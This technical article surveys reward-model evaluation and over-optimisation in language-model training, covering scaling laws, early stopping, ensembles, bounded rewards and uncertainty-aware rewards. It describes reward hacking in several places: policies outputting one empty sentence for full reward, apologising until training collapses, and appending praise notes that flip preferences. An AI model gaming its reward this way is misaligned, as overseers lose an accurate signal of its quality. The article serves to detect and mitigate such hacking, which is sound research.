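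Removing the question may also leave much of its content in place, since solutions often restate the problem. But swapping the question eliminated the whole benefit for the Llama policy, so that reward model was clearly using the question when it had one. A large change in score can also be appropriate. If the numbers in a question change, the old solution is usually wrong and its score should fall. This part of the test measured the size of the change but not its direction, so it cannot distinguish a good reward model from an erratic one.

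Still, the Llama policy kept about 70% of the benefit when the reward model was not given the question. A reward model that relies this heavily on internal consistency could reward a coherent solution to a misread problem, and training might then make such solutions more common.

### A short test protocol

A test of the reward model starts with a few hundred questions from the intended training set and about 16 answers to each, sampled from the policy that will be trained. A reliable checker or a person labels the answers. The reward model's accuracy is how often it scores a correct answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question. Public benchmarks cannot replace this test, because accuracy can change when the answers come from a different model. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on other models' answers was 76% accurate on such answers but 59% accurate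 on the policy's own.

The next step is to compare the spread of scores within each question with the spread across the whole sample. If most of the variation is between questions, the advantage calculation will discard it. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among correct answers; the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 tests this. A generative reward model should score some answers twice, to show how much of the spread is noise, and its verdicts should be checked to see whether they follow from its written reasons.

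The next test is to alter the inputs and record whether the score rises or falls. Changing a number in the question so that a correct solution becomes wrong should lower the solution's score. Rewording the question without changing its meaning should make little difference. Removing the question should make it harder for the reward model to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If removing it makes no difference, the evaluator should look for high-scoring answers that solve the wrong problem.

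The final test is best-of-N selection with several budgets, such as 4, 16 and 64 answers. A larger budget gives the reward model more chances to pick a wrong answer with an unusually high score, so accuracy that falls as the budget grows is an early warning of over-optimisation. In results that Liu and colleagues collected for a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy, accuracy with the EurusRM-7B reward model rose from 69.0% with 4 answers to 72.2% with 64, while accuracy with Math-Shepherd 7B fell from 66.4% to 65.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, Math-Shepherd was slightly ahead at every budget.

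A reward model that fails these checks is a poor choice for training a policy, and even one that passes still needs a short training run in which the resulting policy is evaluated by something other than the reward model.

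## Recognising when a fixed reward model has stopped working

A reward model can pass offline tests and still fail once a policy trains against it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Their only reward was a process reward model, Skywork 1.5B in one run and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B in another.

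With Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model is trained to find wrong steps, and each solution received the score of its worst step, so a solution that made no mathematical claims had no wrong steps to lower its score.

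A policy this small starts out solving very few AIME problems, so its accuracy could not fall much and it had few correct solutions to learn from. The runs show how far reward and accuracy can diverge, but not how often this happens with a more capable policy.

### Why a higher score stops meaning a better answer

All reward models make errors, and training favours the answers they overrate. Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average, with noise accounting for the other point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that in this simple case true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

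Quality can fall when the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. If longer answers were better in the reward model's training data, it may learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so after the policy's answers have become longer than any in that data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

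Optimising against a fixed reward model does not always reduce true quality. An error that adds the same amount to every score, for example, does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of answer selection in which true quality could improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. Which of these happens depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the same answers that optimisation favours.

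### The over-optimisation curve

To measure the decline, Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy using either best-of-n selection or PPO. The gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

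They describe the gold score with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in true reward is then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets the early rate of improvement, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from the number of answers, n: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit results with n up to 60,000.

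The table works through an illustrative best-of-n case with a = 1 and b = 0.3.

| Answers per question (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), which is 1.67 here, and its height is a²/(4b), or 0.83. The curve is flat near the peak, so sampling any number of answers n between 16 and 100 gives at least 96% of the best result. At n = 1,000, about a fifth of the gain is lost. A smaller b makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d. In the experiments, b fell steadily as the proxy reward model got larger.

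With the same a and b, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106, while the best-of-n formula peaks at a KL divergence of 2.8. The real coefficients differ between the two methods, so these numbers don't show which method gives better answers. They do illustrate the experimental finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A safe KL limit found with best-of-n therefore cannot be reused for reinforcement learning.

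Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty worked like early stopping, because the policy moved along the same gold-score curve but not as far. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

A later experiment is compatible with this result, although it seems to contradict it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a policy that won more comparisons. But they compared policies after the same amount of training, not at the same KL divergence, so the stronger penalty may have kept the policy closer to the peak.

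Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with three such methods. When the KL constraint was loose, policies often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d both fitted these results well, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

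### How much optimisation the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit errors.

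The logarithm comes from how little selection can gain. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers. Even if they identified the best one perfectly, it would not be very far above average, because the best of many random draws from a bell curve has an expected value at most 3.7 standard deviations above average for 1,000 draws and 5.3 for a million.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a curve based on M itself. Plain log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the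 preference labels were noisy. The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mainly from the larger proxies.

Additional data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, by only 40%. The theory also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by 1.15 to 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N means about three to ten times as many candidate answers.

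This law gives the height of the peak for a given amount of data, whereas the 2022 formulas also describe the fall after the peak. A trainer who wants to know how much is lost by overshooting still needs those earlier formulas. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies; they only selected or reweighted answers from a frozen one. They increased the data by adding new questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit could come from more varied questions as well as from more comparisons.

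### Measured sensitivity to changed questions and answers

The curves depend on how badly a reward model judges unfamiliar answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using a small reward model that scores summaries. They translated the English source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

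| Text the reward model received | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Source and summaries in English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Source translated | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| Summaries translated | 65.69% | 20.0% |
| Both translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the reward model is and how often it is right. Changing the answers did more damage than changing the questions, both to accuracy and to calibration. This is bad news for training, where the questions usually stay the same and the policy's answers change. (Liu and colleagues attribute the 65.69% to random word changes, but in the original paper it is the figure for translated summaries.)

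In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With many changes, its confidence fell too. Slightly unusual answers may therefore be the most dangerous, and a policy is likely to write such answers as it begins to drift.

One small model and one summarisation dataset are limited evidence, and translation is a more abrupt change than drift during training. But newer reward models are also sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model, by adding a short note to each answer. The notes criticised the better answer and praised the worse one, for instance by stating that an editor had cleared it for use. They reversed some of the model's preferences. A policy could learn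 to add such praise to every answer.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on held-out questions falls. The reward doesn't have to be near its maximum. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an agent with separate points for searching, for answers that looked well sourced and for correct formatting. The reward was about 0.50 while held-out accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A change in the gap between the two scores is more informative than the gap itself, since the scores often use different scales or standards. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric reward rose to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

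Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a failing reward model. The answers may have become too long for the token limit, the checker may no longer be able to read the final answer, or the policy may have memorised its training questions. The trainer can check for each of these. In *What Broke & Why*, doubling the maximum length did not help, which ruled out truncation as the main cause.

Unreadable answers are harder to interpret, because the reward itself may encourage them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning policy whose reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, or 14 fewer correct answers out of 84. Across 16 tasks, accuracy and the share of answers in the required format fell almost together, because the policy had learned to avoid committing to an answer. Repairing the parser would not have fixed this. The logged KL divergence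 was only 0.007 at step 45, so a small divergence does not guarantee safety.

If the reward is near its ceiling and held-out accuracy is also high, the policy has probably mastered the questions and needs harder ones.

Growing length is a weaker sign of failure, because reasoning policies often write more as they learn to solve harder problems, and some growth is normal in other tasks. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the three policies that clearly beat their starting point wrote answers 19% to 34% longer than before, while length at least doubled in the five runs that collapsed. Length can also shrink when a reward model fails, as it did in the one-sentence AIME answers. It helps to check whether the extra text makes answers more accurate on questions of similar difficulty.

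Correcting for length alone may not be enough, since over-optimisation remained when Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to their training objective. Rewording the answers is a broader test of style. Tiwari and colleagues found that the average Skywork reward on held-out AIME problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641 during training. When another model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% did not necessarily reflect better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

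Another sign is disagreement between the reward model and an independent judge, especially if they agreed at the start of training. The policy may have found an error that only one of them makes. But Liu and colleagues note that language models comparing two answers can be biased by the answers' order, their length and whether the judge wrote one of them. The order matters most when the answers are close in quality. As a policy improves, its answers may become more alike, so disagreement can grow without any reward hacking.

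Swapping the order of the answers removes part of this effect. A person can then label a sample of the remaining disagreements to find out which judge is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that both judges are right, since two judges built from similar data may make the same error.

### Early stopping

If quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training and keep the best checkpoint. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that ends a run after two successive falls in a held-out score. They compared it with stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss levels off.

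| Stopping rule | Over-optimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls in held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point (50% or 65% of training) | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The simulated runs suit the rule because the over-optimised ones peaked clearly and then declined, while the healthy ones kept improving. Many real runs level off instead. If the held-out score is flat apart from random noise, any three successive measurements have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over a long run, the rule would almost certainly stop training even though the policy was not over-optimised.

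The rule is safer if it requires a minimum drop. With 200 held-out questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so two falls of one point each are weak evidence of a real decline. The test also has to be frequent: in the simulation, testing every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing every 30% saved less than 1%. Because the trainer uses the held-out score to choose a checkpoint, the final result has to be measured on a separate set of questions.

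Early stopping prevents further damage, but it does not raise the model's peak performance. It also requires a trustworthy held-out score, which is hard to get in the open-ended tasks where trainers most need a reward model.

When only part of the reward is unreliable, the trainer can phase out that part instead of ending the run. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a process reward and an outcome reward. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then reduced that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three task types, the agent scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it reached with the outcome reward alone. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050. This method works only if the outcome reward is reliable enough to train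 on by itself.

### Ensembles

Another option is to score each answer with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. An answer then has to score well on all of them, and their disagreement can also be used to measure uncertainty.

The benefit of averaging several reward models depends on how independent their errors are. With four equally noisy models and uncorrelated errors, averaging cuts the error variance to 25% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same preference pairs are likely to share their most exploitable errors, such as a bias toward longer responses.

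In the AIME runs, the Skywork reward model encouraged elaborate but wrong solutions, while the Qwen one encouraged empty ones. Tiwari and colleagues propose combining reward models with different weaknesses such as these, but they did not test this in training. The scores would first need a common scale, because one of these models estimates the chance of success and the other checks for errors.

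Running several reward models also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. A method called WARM avoids this by averaging their weights into a single model.

### Bounded rewards

Bounding the reward limits how much the policy can gain from an extreme score. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares each answer with a reference answer to the same question:

reward = σ(score − reference score)

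An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. The reward rises to 0.993 for an answer that scores 5 points higher than the reference, and to 0.99995 for one that scores 10 points higher. The policy can therefore gain a lot by beating the reference, but almost nothing by increasing its lead from 5 points to 10, where errors are more likely.

The table shows how often some of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma policies trained with PPO beat the starting policy. DeepSeek-V3 judged the comparisons, with a correction for length.

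| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

All of these policies had trained for one full pass through the data. An earlier checkpoint from the run with unchanged scores would probably have done much better than 0.1%, so the advantage over careful early stopping is smaller than the gap in the table. Clipping may have failed because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the upper limit too.

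PAR helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic. PPO trains this second network to predict rewards, and extreme rewards can destabilise it. GRPO's scaling also undoes much of PAR's bounding. Suppose four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. PAR compresses their rewards into a range of less than 0.007, but GRPO then divides by their standard deviation. The best answer ends up with an advantage of +0.91, compared with +1.34 without PAR, so considerable pressure towards high scores remains.

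Process rewards need a different bound. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can raise it by adding correct but unnecessary steps. Liu and colleagues describe several fixes. One caps the total reward for good steps. Another rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so that most terms cancel in the sum and padding adds little. A third, PURE, bases the reward mainly on the worst step. Relying on the worst step alone is risky because an empty solution has no bad steps, as the Qwen run on AIME shows. PURE also mixes in a small share of rewards from an answer checker.

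Bounding does not change which answer scores higher. If a reward model ranks an apology above a correct solution, it still will after PAR. Correcting the ranking requires new information about which answers are good. Gao and colleagues estimated how much regular retraining on fresh labels could help. If the trainer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can simply be added.

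## Predicting response quality and how far to trust the prediction

Few trainers can afford to collect new labels for every answer the policy writes. A quality predictor can instead give each answer a score r and an estimate s of how far r may be from the answer's true quality. Trainers can then check the scores with a high s and rely on the rest.

The simplest way to use both is to subtract a penalty:

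reward = r − k · s

where k sets how heavily doubt counts. Suppose answer A has a score of 0.90 with an error of 0.30, and answer B has a score of 0.80 with an error of 0.05.

| k | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A gets the higher reward until k reaches 0.4, and B gets it at any larger k. This switch helps only if s is informative. If A is the better answer, a k above 0.4 reverses a correct ranking.

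### Noisy labels and unfamiliar answers

A reward model's scores are uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the labels, called aleatoric uncertainty. People make mistakes or disagree about similar answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't make them agree. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data contained nothing like the answer being scored, and which more data reduces.

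A predicted preference of 50% may mean either that annotators split evenly on such pairs or that the reward model was never trained on any. A stronger judge is likely to help only in the second case, so Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use only the estimate of uncertainty due to missing training data to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger judge.

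A reward model's ignorance is harder to measure than it seems. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of this disagreement can be harmless, because only the differences between a model's scores matter. A model that scores two answers 3 and 2 makes the same comparison as one that scores them 7 and 6.

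*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward-model error, deals with this by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero, so that the scores of all ensemble members are on a similar scale. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting the difference between two answers directly.

### How to estimate the error

An ensemble takes the mean of several reward models' scores as r and their standard deviation as s. Training full copies takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests four methods that need less. The first puts 20 small scoring networks on top of a single frozen language model. The second trains eight sets of small add-on weights, called LoRA adapters. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of one network 20 times and measures how much the score varies. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, scores the answer once and calculates how well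 the training comparisons cover the region where the answer's internal representation lies.

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, outputs a bell curve for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

average of sigmoid(z), where z has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

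The reward model can learn both outputs from ordinary preference labels. Narrower curves raise the probability it assigns to the label when its predicted order matches the label, while wider curves raise it when the order is wrong, by moving that probability towards 50%. The model therefore learns wide curves for answers it tends to misjudge.

PURM bases its error estimate on how much an answer's curve overlaps with those of other recent answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than on σ itself. For two curves with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal, 0.61 when they are two points apart and 0.14 when they are four points apart. An answer that scores far above the rest therefore counts as nearly certain unless its curve is also wide. This is a problem because answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model often have unusually high scores.

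Xu and colleagues use a distance-aware layer, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It calculates

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ represents the pair of answers, λ is a fixed scale, and the matrix Σ summarises the training pairs. Σ is small in directions that the training data covers well and large elsewhere, so u stays close to 1 for familiar pairs and rises for unfamiliar ones. The layer also divides the predicted difference in quality by u, which makes predictions about unfamiliar pairs more cautious. A single model supplies both numbers in one pass, and adding the layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on two benchmarks.

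Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the width of an interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents UARM, which trains a reward model to predict many quantiles of an answer's rating and uses the median as the score. For each held-out answer, UARM counts how many steps between neighbouring quantiles the interval needs to include the true rating. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90% coverage, it would sort these counts and take the 900th. Each new answer gets an interval of that many steps, so the interval is wider when the answer's predicted quantiles are farther apart.

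On average, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the true rating, as long as new answers resemble the held-out ones. Policy training breaks this condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals less reliable. Their method also needs numerical ratings, which are scarcer than preference pairs.

### Which estimates are calibrated

*RewardUQ* compares dropout, the Bayesian head and the two low-compute ensembles on RewardBench, after training on three general preference datasets. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 for predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds. The ensemble of small networks had much worse bounds at 32 billion parameters. The comparison leaves out PURM, SNGP and conformal intervals, so we cannot tell from it whether they are better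 calibrated.

These low errors are less reassuring than they seem. The researchers chose each method's settings partly by requiring low calibration error on validation data. Also, the measure for bounds counts only violations, so a useless interval that includes every possible value would score perfectly.

For this reason *RewardUQ* also counts confident errors, where the intervals of two answers do not overlap but their order is wrong. Its ranking score is

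CT / (T + 0.2 · F) − CF / (F + 0.2 · T)

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong comparisons, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 600 of them confidently. If 50 of its 200 errors are confident, it scores 0.58. If 150 are, it scores 0.30, although its accuracy is the same.

The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

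Even good calibration may not help reinforcement learning. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes evidence that well-calibrated methods often struggle to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a policy solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. A predictor that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but all its advantages are zero because answers to the same problem get the same score.

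The same applies to the error estimate. Sun and colleagues found that PURM's uncertainty was higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese data than on chat, so it can detect an unfamiliar subject. But if the uncertainty penalty is the same for every answer to a mathematics problem, subtracting the group mean removes it.

### Penalising and down-weighting uncertain scores

Sun and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO on chat prompts. A smaller version of GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

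| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five reward models, mean score | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five reward models, mean minus a variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Five reward models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

Ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak, while PURM delayed the decline and raised the peak. Each win rate comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, so small differences mean little. Although overlap is a weak measure, it worked better in training than using σ directly. The size of the penalty was critical. PURM did best with k = 10. Without the penalty, it performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, and with k = 50 it failed to learn a stable strategy.

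Banerjee and colleagues apply the caution to the KL penalty instead, so that the policy stays closer to the reference model where scores are doubtful:

r − s² · log(π / π_ref)

If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to write each of answers A and B from the first example, the penalty is 0.21 for A and 0.006 for B. In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one. Taking the errors into account cut that to 0.15%, but the simulation used the true variance of the errors, which a real trainer has to estimate. In experiments with language models on general text, the cautious policies' rewards varied less from run to run. The researchers note that ordinary optimisation can do better when the scores are accurate.

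UARM reduces the weight of uncertain answers in GRPO. It converts the width of each interval into a noise variance nᵢ, subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to get V, and calculates

advantage = V / (V + nᵢ) · (rᵢ − group mean) / √V

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for a brief tip. The reward model scores a concise answer 8 and a padded one 20, and the four answers average 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

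Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The formula reduces the padded answer's advantage to +0.40, but it also lowers the concise answer's advantage, to −0.22. The concise answer is still below the group mean because the padded answer counts fully in that mean. Applying the same weights to the mean would lower it to about 6.1 and put the concise answer above it.

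Pan and colleagues report no policy training, so the effect of this weighting on reward hacking is untested. They did show that scores with narrow intervals are more accurate. On the half of the UltraFeedback chat data with the narrowest intervals, UARM's scores explained 79% of the variation in ratings. The best alternative explained 77% on its own most certain half, and a reward model without error estimates explained 56% on a random half.

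### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A penalty discourages doubtful answers whether or not they are good. Xu and colleagues instead send doubtful comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is much more accurate than their reward model but much slower. Their reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than 7,000 human-labelled pairs. One round of policy training works as follows.

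1. The policy writes four answers to a question, which make six pairs.
2. The reward model compares each pair in both orders, and the training code averages the results to remove any bias from the order. This gives a difference in quality and an uncertainty u.
3. If u is no higher than a set threshold, the difference stands. Otherwise the code sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing and then picks a winner or declares a tie.
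4. The code converts the verdict into a difference of +2, −2 or 0. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of preference.
5. The advantage of each answer is its average difference from the other three, as in RLOO.

Suppose the reward model scores the first of four answers 0.4 and 0.2 points above two others and 1.0 below the last. The first answer's advantage is the average of these differences, −0.13. If the third comparison is uncertain and the judge rates the first answer higher, +2 replaces the −1.0 and the advantage rises to +0.87, so training encourages the answer instead of discouraging it.

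Xu and colleagues tested whether u selects the right pairs by comparing it with sending the same number of pairs at random. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Mathematics, by uncertainty | Mathematics, at random | Code, by uncertainty | Code, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.5 | 59.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| 2.0% | 60.0 | 60.2 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
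| 10.7% | 64.9 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| 26.7% | 73.8 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 63.6 |
| 44.1% | 83.5 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 69.9 |
| 100% | 95.7 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

The shares are for the whole benchmark, which also covers chat and safety. Choosing pairs by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random at 2%, but clearly better from about 11% upwards. The gains are large partly because this reward model was little better than guessing on mathematics and code. On the easier chat part of RewardBench, the reward model was 95.8% accurate and the judge 95.5%, so using the judge for every pair would not have improved accuracy.

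Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. With 44.1% of pairs routed to the judge, choosing them by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for choosing them at random. Average accuracy over the whole benchmark was 4.8 points higher with uncertainty routing. Interpolating between the random runs suggests an advantage of about 3.4 points for the same computing time.

The policy training used general chat prompts, and its results were much less clear. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% with 18.3% of pairs routed by uncertainty, and 28.5% with about the same share routed at random. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. But uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, so it probably has a small benefit.

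Routing may help more in training on mathematics or code, where the judge outscored the reward model by more than 30 points, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Two sources of error in step scores

Process reward models that predict a partial solution's chance of success have an additional source of error, because their training labels depend on which language model was used to create them. That model completes each partial solution several times, often 16, and the label is the share of completions that are correct.

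Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the total error into two parts:

score − q_current = (score − q_label) + (q_label − q_current)

Here q_label is the true success rate of the model that produced the labels, and q_current is that of the model now solving the problem. The first part is the reward model's error, and the second is the difference between the two models' success rates. Suppose the score is 0.80, the labelling model succeeds 75% of the time and the current model succeeds 40% of the time. The score is 0.40 too high for the current model, but only 0.05 of this is the reward model's error. More labels from the same labelling model would not remove the other 0.35.

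Qiao and colleagues measured the mismatch by scoring partial solutions to problems with images and having a weak 2-billion-parameter model complete them. The scores were too high on average, especially on an unfamiliar benchmark. This error would change during policy training, because a policy that starts out weaker than the labelling model could eventually overtake it, and the same scores would then be too low.

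BayesianPRM is an ensemble of scoring layers with two adjustments. A small network, trained on held-out labels, gives more weight to the layers likely to be accurate for a given partial solution. A second step shifts weight towards the layers with lower scores. On four benchmarks of reasoning about images, calibration error was 28% lower than with a standard process reward model. Average accuracy when choosing among 16 answers rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, while a majority vote reached 54.3%.

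The second step can only partly correct the mismatch, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest score in the ensemble. If all the layers learned from the same strong solver and predict between 0.7 and 0.8, no set of weights can bring the average down to 0.40. Correcting the rest requires completions from the current policy. Qiao and colleagues did not train a policy with their scores.

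### How the approach can fail

Neither a penalty nor a threshold guards against a wrong score when s is small, which happens if the members of an ensemble share a bias and agree on the wrong score. It is unknown whether any of these estimates would have flagged the one-sentence answers that earned full reward in the AIME run. If the scorer and the error estimate both stay frozen, r − k · s may also be a fixed reward, and the policy can learn to find answers where r is too high and s is too low.

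Penalties can also suppress good answers. Suppose a policy produces a correct but unusual proof, with a score of 0.95 and an error of 0.40. Once k exceeds 0.43, answer B from the first example gets a higher reward. This matters most in reasoning, where training is supposed to find methods the policy rarely used before. *RewardUQ* cites work that instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. A bonus makes sense if someone will check the unusual answers, but otherwise it rewards the policy for producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

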